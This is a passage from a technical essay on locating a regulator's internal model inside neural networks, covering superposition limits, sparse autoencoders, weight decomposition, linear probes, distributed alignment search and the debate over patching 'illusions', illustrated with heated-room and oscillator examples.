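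According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), features that are important, often active or in need of low error tend to receive cleaner directions. A regulator that always faces the same disturbance uses its internal model at every step, so that model may well have dimensions of its own, which would make it easier to find. A language model that can follow hundreds of processes, but rarely follows more than a few in one text, gains more from packing its models of them into shared dimensions.

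### Thousands of features in hundreds of dimensions

With more dimensions, the overlaps can be small, but they can't all be zero. For N directions of length one in n dimensions, the Welch bound states that the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

√((N − n)/(n(N − 1))).

For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the lower bound on the largest overlap is about 0.041. The root-mean-square overlap cannot fall below this bound either, so pushing some overlaps below it raises others above it. Random directions do almost as well as the best arrangement, with a typical overlap of 0.044.

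One active feature thus hardly disturbs the reading of another. Suppose 20 features are active at strength 1. If the overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel, and the reading of an inactive feature is typically off by 0.041 × √20, or about 0.18. If the noise follows a bell curve and the network counts any reading above 0.5 as active, it will wrongly count about 14 of the 4,076 inactive features as active. A threshold of 0.7 would reduce these errors to fewer than one on average, but the network would also miss about one of the 20 active features.

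### What overlap does to an internal model

An oscillator needs two dimensions, so a linear system with a 512-dimensional state can hold at most 256 oscillators in linearly independent invariant subspaces. Oscillators with different frequencies always occupy linearly independent subspaces in a linear system, so a 257th frequency can't fit. A network that models more processes than this has to reuse directions, and it needs a nonlinearity to change the update rule depending on which process is present.

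For example, a single plane could rotate at 9 radians per second when one disturbance is present and at 11 when another is. The plane copies each disturbance exactly as long as only one is present at a time. Copying both at once would take four numbers, and the plane has only two. An analyst who fitted one linear rule to equal amounts of data from each disturbance alone would find a frequency of 10, which neither disturbance has.

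Even a small overlap can disrupt an internal model, and the harm depends on where the leak enters. Suppose a network controls the heated room and stores its integrator's value z along one direction. An unrelated feature, such as today being a holiday, has a value of 5 and an overlap of 0.04 with the direction that drives the heater, so the heater supplies 0.2 degrees too much. Feedback corrects this. With a heat loss of 2, the error returns to zero once z reaches 1.8 and stays at zero for the rest of the holiday, but z no longer equals the heat loss. When the holiday ends, the room becomes 0.2 degrees too cold and recovers an hour later.

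If the same leak enters where the integrator receives the error, the rule becomes "next z = z + e + 0.2". Then z stops changing only when e is −0.2, so the room stays 0.2 degrees too warm for the whole holiday. The controller also fails the error feedback condition, because the next z depends on the holiday even when the error is zero.

### Computing with overlapping features

Networks can store far more features than they can compute with. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that have to compute many simple functions at once, such as "feature A and feature B are both active". They proved that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such functions, whereas the number of features that n neurons can represent may grow exponentially with n.

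A counting argument gives the lower bound on a network's size. Suppose a network design has to be able to output 4,096 features in any order, with the weights determining the order. There are 4,096! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 43,000 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 5,400 weights, or a square matrix with 74 neurons on each side. Doubling the number of neurons quadruples the number of weights, so the amount of computation a network can hold grows roughly with the square of its width.

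Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to this limit, using roughly √m neurons for m outputs. A construction from the same year by Vaintrob, Mendel, Hänni and Chan needs about m^(2/3) neurons. For a million outputs, that means 10,000 neurons instead of 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, Vaintrob and colleagues showed that randomly initialised networks are likely to imitate their construction, so training might produce something similar without anyone designing it.

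An internal model requires more than one logical operation. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which corrects the error calculations in an earlier post, *Circuits in Superposition*, considers whole small networks, or circuits, packed into a large one. If a network of width D contains T circuits of width d, with at most z active on any input, the typical error stays small only while zTd²/D² is small. Every circuit stays reliable only if T is at most roughly D²/(z²d²).

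The errors build up over two layers. Active circuits spill some of their signal into neurons they share with inactive circuits. An inactive circuit has no signal of its own, but its weights are still in the network, so in the next layer they process this spill and return it to the active circuits as noise.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the theory on circuits that closely resemble the oscillators of control theory. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector x by a fixed angle at every layer. A plain rotation would not work because it preserves the length of whatever it receives, including noise that has leaked into an inactive circuit. Each circuit therefore has a switch α, which is 1 when the circuit is active and 0 when it is not:

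next x = ReLU(Rx + 2α − 1) − α,

where R is the rotation. With α = 1, this reduces to Rx, because adding 1 keeps the numbers positive until the ReLU has acted. With α = 0, the ReLU turns any small input into zero. A further pair of neurons resets α to exactly 0 or 1 at each layer, provided its error is below 0.25.

The experimenters set the weights by hand to fit 557 of these circuits, each of width 4, into a network of width 1,000. When only one circuit was active at a time, each of the 557 did better than guessing the average for the first two rotations. With two active, this held only for the first rotation, and with three, at least one circuit failed immediately. Once the noise grew large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons produced more noise. The experimenters call this a "seizure".

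In the discussion below the post, one of the experimenters puts the reliable range at Td²/D² below about 0.004. For a network of width 1,000 and circuits of width 4, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit if each had its own neurons. A network ten times as wide could hold 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. The experimenters stress that their method is general and that there are better ways to pack rotations. A controller may have to run for thousands of steps, but these circuits became unreliable after three or four. Feedback could correct some of the drift, but only if the drift affected the error.

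### One behaviour in several attention heads

Attention can spread a mechanism over several units even when there is no shortage of dimensions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) examined a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In one layer, one head attended mostly to the preceding token, and several others attended to it to a lesser extent. The researchers traced much of this behaviour to a single pair of weight components, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, that extended across the heads. When they removed the pair's contribution, every head that had attended strongly to recent tokens stopped doing so. Disabling only the most obvious head would have left part of the mechanism running.

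The cache adds a second kind of spreading. If several heads each compute part of the sum of the errors stored at different positions, no single head's output equals z, and no single cached vector contains it.

### Features as the units

One way to deal with superposition is to replace neurons with features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, from which a few at a time are enough to rebuild any activation vector h. It computes

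f = ReLU(Eh + b),  h′ = Df + c,

where f lists how active each feature is and the columns of D are the feature directions. Training minimises |h − h′|² plus a penalty on the total activity in f, or keeps only the k largest entries. A transcoder has the same form but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it describes a step of computation as well as the information present.

These dictionaries can be enormous. Adler and Shavit cite work that identified about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. According to that work, the true number is probably orders of magnitude higher. Reconstruction is also far from complete. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10 per cent of its training compute.

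A second failure is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on their small model, and the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. So the number of features partly reflects the analyst's choice of dictionary size.

Splitting would be especially misleading for an oscillator. Its state moves around a circle in a plane, so two dimensions describe it fully. But a dictionary with 36 directions spaced evenly around the circle can approximate any point on it using one active feature, with an error of at most 9 per cent. The sparsity penalty may favour this solution. The analyst would then see 36 features becoming active one after another, none of which oscillates as the disturbance does, and would find the oscillator only by recognising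 that the 36 directions lie in one plane.

### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights instead of its activations. It resembles singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that singular value decomposition can't identify mechanisms in superposition and handles only one layer at a time. The paper introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for components that are each as simple as possible and add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. The method estimates each component's importance from gradients, keeps the k most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the network's output.

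*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same aims more cheaply. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

and there may be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) offers a helpful way to think about such a part: v is the direction it reads and u the direction it writes. A second network learns to predict each part's importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then sets the part's strength to a random value between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. An unimportant part may thus be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between.

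This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose a decomposition replaced the rule for the oscillator's plane with 36 narrow rules and marked only one as important at a time. When training switched on some of the others, they would add their outputs and spoil the result.

Bushnaq and colleagues made the test stricter by also searching for the combination of strengths that does the most damage. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices of their small language model into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 were important at each token. The table gives the model's prediction loss (lower is better) and the share of the original training compute that would have produced the same loss.

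| Parts switched on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

When the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many parts available, the number in use stayed about the same, so this method avoided the splitting that affected the transcoders. It also reconstructed the model better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, although this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the methods on matching objectives.

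The decomposition is much less reliable in the worst case. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations of parts labeled unimportant, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. After 160 steps, it was 25. Some parts that the method labels unimportant can therefore severely distort the output in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, but they don't know how much is enough.

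The results suggest that this model is far from the theoretical limit on computation in superposition. It uses about 415 parts per matrix on average, while the residual stream has 768 dimensions. One contributor to *Rotations in Superposition* reports a similar impression from early work on GPT-2 Small, where it seemed rare to find more rank-one pieces than neurons in a layer.

Such counts could be too low, because one rank-one part can combine several mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a construction from *Ping pong computation in superposition* in which 64 circuits share layers of 21 neurons, with only one circuit active at a time. Each group of eight circuits adds up to a single rank-one matrix, so a decomposition could produce eight parts instead of 64. The researchers penalized frequently used parts to discourage this, but still saw signs of parts with two unrelated functions.

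### Whether these units could form a controller

A feature can hold a controller's value, and a weight component can hold part of its rule. A set of components can form a controller only if it is closed while the error is zero, meaning that whatever its members read depends only on what members of the set have written. For example, the oscillator with p′ = 9q and q′ = −9p has one component that reads q and writes to p, and another that reads p and writes to q. Neither component oscillates alone, but the two form a closed set because each reads only what the other writes.

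None of the training objectives above rewards closure, so an analyst would have to look for closed sets after training. The existing method of grouping components is poorly suited to this. Bushnaq and colleagues group components that tend to be important at the same token, and they note that this misses mechanisms that work across positions. For example, a component that stores a value and one that reads it 50 tokens later could end up in different groups.

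Decomposing a network's weights can also miss an integrator. The matrix G of the controller with two units has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). It is a single rank-one part that reads the difference between the units and writes back its negative, which produces the fading motion r. The integrator does not appear in the decomposition because G maps the direction (1, 1) to zero. A transformer's residual stream and cache similarly preserve information without any weights acting on it. A decomposition might find the components that write an error into storage and those that read the total, but not the dynamics that match a constant disturbance, because those would lie in what the weights leave unchanged.

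Features and weight components are easiest to separate when different inputs use different ones. A dedicated regulator uses its internal model at every step, along with everything else it needs, which also makes the model harder to separate. Separation may still be possible, because the decomposition isolated the pair of components behind attention to recent tokens even though one was important at 97 per cent of tokens and the other at almost 100 per cent.

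An analyst could also vary the controller's task. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) adapts parameter decomposition to find only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data, which takes much less computation than decomposing the whole model. Using this method on recordings with a steady heat loss and then on recordings with an alternating one might show which components the controller needs only when the disturbance changes.

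## Finding a candidate subspace and testing that the network uses it

Features and weight components give an analyst thousands of units, and an internal model may need several of them together. The analyst can instead start from a quantity that the internal model would have to represent, such as the heat loss in the room, and look for the directions in activation space that encode it. Directions that correlate with the quantity are fairly easy to find. To show that the network uses them, an experimenter has to change the activations and observe the output, and even then the result can be misleading.

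### Reading a quantity with a linear probe

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that predicts a known quantity. Suppose a network has controlled the heated room through many kinds of weather. An analyst records the activation vector h at one layer together with the heat loss d at that moment, then chooses weights p and a constant c to minimise the sum of

(p·h + c − d)²

over the recordings. If the probe also predicts d in recordings that played no part in the fit, d is linearly decodable from h.

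Decodability shows little more than that the information is present. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units. It takes a number x, stores it as the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. A probe reads x from the first unit without error, but that unit has no connection to the output, so changing its value doesn't change the output.

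Probe results are harder to interpret when the regulator works well. While the room is on target, the integrator's value z, the heat supplied u and the heat loss d are equal, so a probe for d will succeed even on activations that only record the latest output. Recordings made while the room is off target help, because u = z + 1.5e then differs from z.

### Swapping coordinates between two runs

Interchange intervention is another name for the patching used in the permutation experiments. It tests whether the network uses a variable, not just whether the variable is present in the activations. Part of the activations from one run, the source, is copied into another run, the base. If the copied part holds a certain variable, the base run's output should change as though only that variable had been set to its value in the source run.

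Copying whole neurons fails when the variable is spread over several of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the two hidden values sum to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. If the first unit stood for p, copying its value from the source to the base would change the output to "true". But the copy gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees yields two coordinates that equal p and q, and copying the first of these gives the right output.

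Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The experimenter picks a layer and a number of coordinates k, and the patched state is

h_patched = Rᵀ(k coordinates of Rh_source, the other coordinates of Rh_base),

where R is an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects without stretching. The experimenter also writes down a hypothesis, a small program with named variables, and makes the corresponding swap there. Training then looks for the R that minimises

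Σ Loss(network's output after the swap, program's output after the swap),

summed over many pairs of base and source. The network's own weights stay fixed. The final score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer.

In the main test, the network is given four objects, w, x, y and z, and must determine whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value. For the base (A, A, B, C), the first statement is true and the second false, so the answer is "no". Copying the value of "w equals x" from a source input in which it is false should change the answer to "yes". In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, DAS reached 100 per cent accuracy with eight coordinates for each statement and 88 per cent with one coordinate each, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A brute-force search over groups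 of whole neurons reached at most 60 per cent. Under a rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object and leaves all comparisons until the end, accuracy never exceeded 55 per cent.

Geiger and colleagues next tested BERT, a 12-layer language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. In layer 9 they again found a perfect match, with 256 coordinates for whether the first word implies the second ("taxi" implies "car") and 256 for whether the sentences contain a negation. But they could split the first set of coordinates into the identities of the two words with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. The apparent relation was therefore the two word identities stored side by side. The same search in the equality network did no better than chance, so that network seems to represent the relation itself.

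These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the data on which DAS learned the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. It had no success with small networks, but when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, it found random structure through which it could steer the output. Wide layers, such as those in modern language models, give the search many candidate subspaces.

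### Dividing the space without a hypothesis

DAS can only find variables that a researcher has already proposed. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, try to divide the whole activation space without labels. They observe that many features exclude one another. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other word. Such features can share a subspace with little interference, as in the toy networks that showed superposition. A group of them behaves like a variable that takes one value at a time.

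To find such groups, their method rotates the space, cuts it into blocks of coordinates, and minimises

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ (distance from hₙ to its nearest neighbour, measured within block s)

over rotations R, for N recorded activations. Suppose three mutually exclusive features lie in the horizontal plane and two more lie along the vertical axis. Seen from above, the activations fall on three lines, so each has a close neighbour. If a block instead combines the vertical axis with one horizontal axis, the activations spread over the whole block and lie further apart. To choose block sizes, the method starts with small blocks and merges any two whose mutual information (the amount that one reveals about the other) stays above a threshold.

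On a toy network with 40 features in two exclusive groups, this recovered the two subspaces almost exactly. In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn took five pieces of information that earlier research had traced, such as the identity of the previous token, and patched each block in turn. They measured how concentrated the effect was in one block with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 if one block accounts for the whole effect. Their partition averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for blocks built from sparse-autoencoder features and 0.21 for random blocks. They chose the settings that did best on these tests, which slightly favours their method.

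The strongest evidence comes from a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The prompt states falsely that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asks for the field, so the model can either copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". It normally copied about 60 per cent of the time. Replacing one block of 256 dimensions with activations from a prompt about an invented person raised this to 100 per cent, which suggests that the block carried the information about Planck needed to recall "Physics". Replacing the same block with activations from a prompt that disrupted only the copying had no such effect, and a different block of 64 dimensions mattered for copying.

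This kind of search could help separate the two oscillators, with frequencies 9 and 11, that clustering failed to separate. If each oscillator has a fixed amplitude and the recordings start at random phases, the state traces a circle in each oscillator's own plane but fills a ring or a disc in the planes of the two clusters. Neighbouring points are closer together on a circle, so the objective favours the correct planes. An integrator is harder to find. Huang and Hahn began with blocks of at least 32 dimensions and expect to have missed variables that occupy fewer. The method also merges variables that vary together, so it would tend to put z and u into one block if the recordings covered the room only when it was on target.

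### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) selects directions by what they make a model say. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the residual stream alters the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h_layer.

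Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. The "J-space" is the set of all sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. Despite its name, it is not a linear subspace. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so unrestricted sums of the directions could reach practically every point.

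Swapping components in this space can change reasoning that the model does not write out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, although the word "spider" appeared nowhere. When the researchers swapped the spider component for the ant component, it answered 6. The swap worked 70 per cent of the time over 50 such prompts.

The same experiments show that much of a good probe can have little effect on the network's answer. For 90 prompts of this type, the researchers built a probe for the unspoken concept by taking the average activation on prompts that imply it and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They split each probe into its J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, and swapping the remainder did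 so in 28 per cent. Some of the remainder's effect might have come from later layers recomputing the concept and writing it back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the J-space coordinates at their original values, the 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent.

Whether the model uses a representation also depends on the task. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A probe could read the concept about equally well in both cases, so probing could not have predicted the difference.

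The most relevant result for finding an internal model comes from a task in which a language model continues a text with lines of a fixed width. To do this, it has to keep track of the characters on each line, much as the integrator keeps a running total of errors. No numbers appeared in the J-space during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. So the J-space picks out what a model can report or reason with flexibly and leaves out routine processing, which may well include a regulator's running total.

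### How a patch can create the variable it seems to find

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction and seeing the expected change in output does not prove that the network stores the variable there. Suppose u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. Direction u carries the information, but no later part of the network reads it. Later parts do read v, but its value is the same on every normal input. Patching u alone therefore has no effect, and patching v alone only copies a value that is already there.

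Now suppose we patch along the diagonal, w = (u + v)/√2, when the activation's component along u is 0 in the base run and 4 in the source run, and its component along v is 0 in both. The component along w is then 0 in the base run and 4/√2 in the source run, so the patch adds (4/√2)w, which equals 2u + 2v. The patch has therefore added half the difference along u, which the network does not use, to the activation's component along v, which the network does use.

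In the network with three hidden units, u is the first unit and v is the second. The table shows a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal does exactly as well as the third unit, which carries the signal in normal operation. A training procedure such as DAS rewards any patch that has the right effect on the output, so it does not favor the third unit over the diagonal. In a room controller, u might be a log of heat loss that no other component reads, and v the switch for a spare heater that never comes on in normal operation. A patch along their diagonal would change the heating in the expected way, and the analyst would report the log as part of the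 internal model.

MLP layers have many directions that don't affect later computation. In GPT-2 Small, a matrix compresses each MLP layer's 3,072 numbers to 768, leaving at least 2,304 such dimensions. Makelov and colleagues used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads pass on which of the two names came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. DAS nevertheless found a direction in that MLP with a sizeable effect. The table compares it with a direction in the residual stream. The middle column gives the average percentage fall in the model's preference for the right name, and a fall of more than 100 per cent means the preference reversed.

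| Activations copied | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the main name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the unread part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, and copying the entire MLP activation, which contains the direction, has no such effect. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. This is evidence against the idea that such a patch locates something the layer has learned.

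They consider the residual stream safer because everything the network computes at a token position passes through it, so nothing can bypass the patch. This protection is incomplete for an agent that acts over many steps, because later tokens also read the cache, and a value can travel from one hour to the next without passing through the patched vector.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

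Several of the researchers behind DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept Makelov et al.'s mathematics but disagree that it shows an "illusion". Earlier layers make activations vary in certain directions, and later layers read certain directions, but the two sets generally overlap only partly. A genuine distributed representation will therefore have a part that later layers don't read, and removing that part may weaken the representation.

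Their example is the third unit of the small network, which everybody agrees carries the signal. Its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the third unit would be an illusion too. But the output is this low because the readable part has a length of only 0.45, which weakens the patch. The usual definition of patching along a direction requires a length of one, and rescaling the readable part to that length gives the full 5. The diagonal's readable part, rescaled the same way, also gives 5, because the network's output depends on a single combination of its units and the readable part of any direction lies along that combination. The test therefore can't distinguish the two cases in the small network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, since a rotation of the hidden layer exchanges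 the roles. In GPT-2 the readable part can lie in a space of up to 768 dimensions, and the test is more informative.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about measurement. The MLP patch flipped 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that answers correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, and they would count that as finding nothing. A large proportional fall in preference can leave behaviour unchanged. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that networks often spread a signal over several components, so three with this much influence would together flip the answer. Even so, an experimenter who insisted on high interchange accuracy would not have concluded that GPT-2 stores the order of the names in this MLP direction.

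The second experiment of Makelov and colleagues, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is weaker evidence. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to implement the rule "give the source's answer", and many directions could do that. The experiment on names does not have this flaw, because its test sentences used new names, objects and wording.

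Both groups located the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8 and found little in the MLP. They disagree about what to call a direction that affects the output under intervention but that the network doesn't normally use. Such a direction can't serve as an internal model, because the network has to use its internal model without intervention.

### Choices that affect the result

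A larger subspace gives a patch more ways to succeed, but the patch also copies more irrelevant information. In GPT-2, patching one direction in the residual stream flipped 74.8 per cent of answers, while copying all 768 dimensions flipped 54.8 per cent. It makes sense to report accuracy for a range of subspace sizes k and look for the smallest one after which accuracy stops improving. A variant called Boundless DAS learns the size along with the rotation. Extra dimensions don't prevent misleading patches, which Makelov and colleagues also found with 100-dimensional subspaces.

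Variables appear and disappear between layers. DAS found the equality network's two comparisons in the first layer, but by the third it did no better than chance. In GPT-2, the score for the order of the names rose from 11 per cent before layer 8 to about 69 per cent after it. Wu and colleagues also tested that layer's attention heads one at a time, and every one scored 0, so a search limited to single heads would have missed the information. The two most important heads together scored below 20 per cent, and only much larger groups came close to the full result.

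Token position matters for similar reasons. The order of the names was present at the last token and almost entirely absent from earlier ones. Huang and Hahn did not know where Qwen2.5 handled its two kinds of knowledge, so they patched all positions at once. Patching every position may be necessary in a controller that runs for hours, because a patch at one token leaves the older errors in the cache, and the network can recompute the original value from them.

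The choice of base and source determines which variable the test identifies. If all pairs come from rooms on target, a subspace that stores the last heater setting will pass as the integrator. A pair with the same heater setting but different values of z can distinguish the two. For example, if z is 2 and the error is 1 in the base, and z is 3.5 and the error is 0 in the source, the heater supplies 3.5 degrees in both. Copying a record of the heater setting from the source into the base would change nothing, but copying z would raise the heat to 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 degrees.

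DAS fits its rotation to data, so the test data must differ from the training data by more than random noise. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when the training sentences contain only a few names. For the room, held-out tests should include heat losses outside the training range, other starting temperatures and, if the controller is a language model, other wordings of the prompt. Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how high a score the search can reach when the network has learned nothing.

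Swaps show that a subspace can change the output, and ablation tests whether the network needs it. In the J-space experiments, removing the ten most active directions at each token, over a wide band of layers, brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification. This contrast is more informative than the drop in accuracy alone. Redundant copies can hide the damage from ablation, as can backup components that become active only when the usual ones fail.

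Ablating the complement, by contrast, tests whether the subspace is sufficient by itself. The integrator in the two-unit controller passed this test because it removed the error without the fading component. In a language model, the complement contains nearly everything, including the ability to read the prompt, so ablating it would tell us little. An experimenter can instead replace the complement with its value from a source run while holding the candidate subspace at its original value. If the output still follows the source run, the network also carries the variable outside the candidate. The clamp that reduced the J-space remainder from 28 per cent to 6 is a test of this kind.

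### From a causal variable to a model

A candidate that passes all these tests is a causal variable, meaning that the network holds the quantity there and its output depends on it. The internal model principle also requires the variable to change by itself as the environment does. DAS does not test this because its hypotheses are acyclic programs, which lead from inputs through intermediate variables to an output and never return to an earlier variable.

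Suppose the two-unit controller is holding its plant on target against a disturbance of 2, so that both units are at 2. In a source run with a disturbance of 3, both are at 3. Copying the integrator m from the source changes the state to (3, 3), and copying only unit z1 changes it to (3, 2). Since the controller's output is −z1, both patches immediately change it from −2 to −3, and both get a perfect score on a test of the next action. If the experimenter then holds the error input at zero, the state (3, 3) does not change, but the state (3, 2) drifts to (2.5, 2.5), which brings the output to −2.5.

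## Testing whether the candidate reproduces the environment's dynamics

The drift from (3, 2) to (2.5, 2.5) appears only after the error input has been held at zero for some time, so a test of the dynamics has to follow the candidate over many steps and control the network's input throughout. The table lists five measurements based on Wonham's theorem. In it, z is the candidate's value, a short list of numbers that an analyst reads from the network's state.

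| Measurement | Question | Basis in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Does z predict its own next value as well without the rest of the state as with it? | The controller is autonomous while the error is zero |
| Spectrum | Do the eigenvalues of z's update rule match the exosystem's? | The controller's dynamics copy the exosystem's |
| Injectivity | Does z determine the exosystem's state? | Different exosystem states have different controller states |
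| Continuation | Does z keep changing correctly while the error input stays at zero? | The copy needs no input on target |
| Survival | Does z follow the same rule after the plant changes? | Robust regulation requires error feedback |

### A disturbance that repeats every 12 steps

Suppose the disturbance is d = 3p, where p is one coordinate of a point that moves around a circle by 30 degrees a step. With q as the other coordinate, the exosystem's rule is

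next p = 0.866p − 0.5q,  next q = 0.5p + 0.866q.

Its eigenvalues are 0.866 ± 0.5i. Their modulus is 1, so the oscillation neither grows nor fades, and their angle is 30 degrees, which gives the period of 12 steps.

A candidate can do well on a closure test even when half of the model is missing. Suppose the analyst has found p but not q. p alone explains 75 per cent of the variance in its own next value, and adding q raises this to 100. If the period is 100 steps instead, p alone explains 99.6 per cent, and few analysts would look for q. Predicting a quarter of a period ahead reveals that q is missing, because p alone then explains none of the variance.

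Recordings of a well-regulated system also cannot show whether a candidate is closed. In the two-unit controller, z1 and z2 are equal when the system is on target, so z1's current value perfectly predicts its next value even though z1 is not autonomous. An experimenter therefore has to create states in which the two units differ, such as (3, 2). From that state, z1 drifts while the average of the two units stays constant.

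To measure the spectrum, the analyst fits a matrix F so that next z ≈ Fz and computes F's eigenvalues. Even a modulus of 0.98 instead of 1 halves the copy's amplitude in about 34 steps. An error in the angle is just as serious. If the angle is 29 degrees a step instead of 30, the copy is half a cycle out of phase after 180 steps and adds to the disturbance instead of cancelling it.

The 0.98 may also come from measurement noise. If random noise adds 2 per cent to the variance of each recorded coordinate, least squares divides the true matrix by 1.02, which turns a modulus of 1 into 0.98. Fitting over longer intervals distinguishes the two explanations. Over 12 steps, a real decay would lower the fitted modulus to 0.78, whereas noise alone would still give 0.98.

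To show injectivity, a probe has to recover both p and q, because the disturbance d alone does not distinguish all 12 exosystem states. Over its 12 steps, d takes only seven different values, since it passes through most of them once while rising and once while falling.

Removing a network's input can show whether a unit models the disturbance or only follows a measurement of it. Suppose the network receives such a measurement, and a unit moves halfway towards it at each step. While the measurement arrives, the unit oscillates with a period of exactly 12 steps, and a matrix fitted to its current and previous values has the right eigenvalues. If the measurement drops to zero, the unit loses half its value at every step, whereas an internal model would keep oscillating at the same amplitude.

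For survival, the experimenter could weaken the actuator by 10 per cent. The amplitude of the control action then has to rise from 3 to 3.33, but the angle must remain 30 degrees a step. A network that had memorised a list of 12 actions would keep the old amplitude. (A clock with the right period can pass several of these tests without regulating anything.)

### How exact the copy has to be

Training rewards small errors, and a regulator can achieve them with an inexact copy. Suppose the integrator in the heated room leaks, so that next z = λz + e with λ below 1, and the controller still supplies u = z + 1.5e. Setting every quantity equal to its next value gives a remaining error of

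e = d / (2 + 1/(1 − λ)).

The table gives this error for a heat loss of 2 degrees an hour.

| λ | Time for z to halve with no input | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0 |
| 0.999 | 693 hours | 0.002 degrees |
| 0.98 | 34 hours | 0.04 degrees |
| 0.9 | 7 hours | 0.17 degrees |
| 0.5 | 1 hour | 0.5 degrees |

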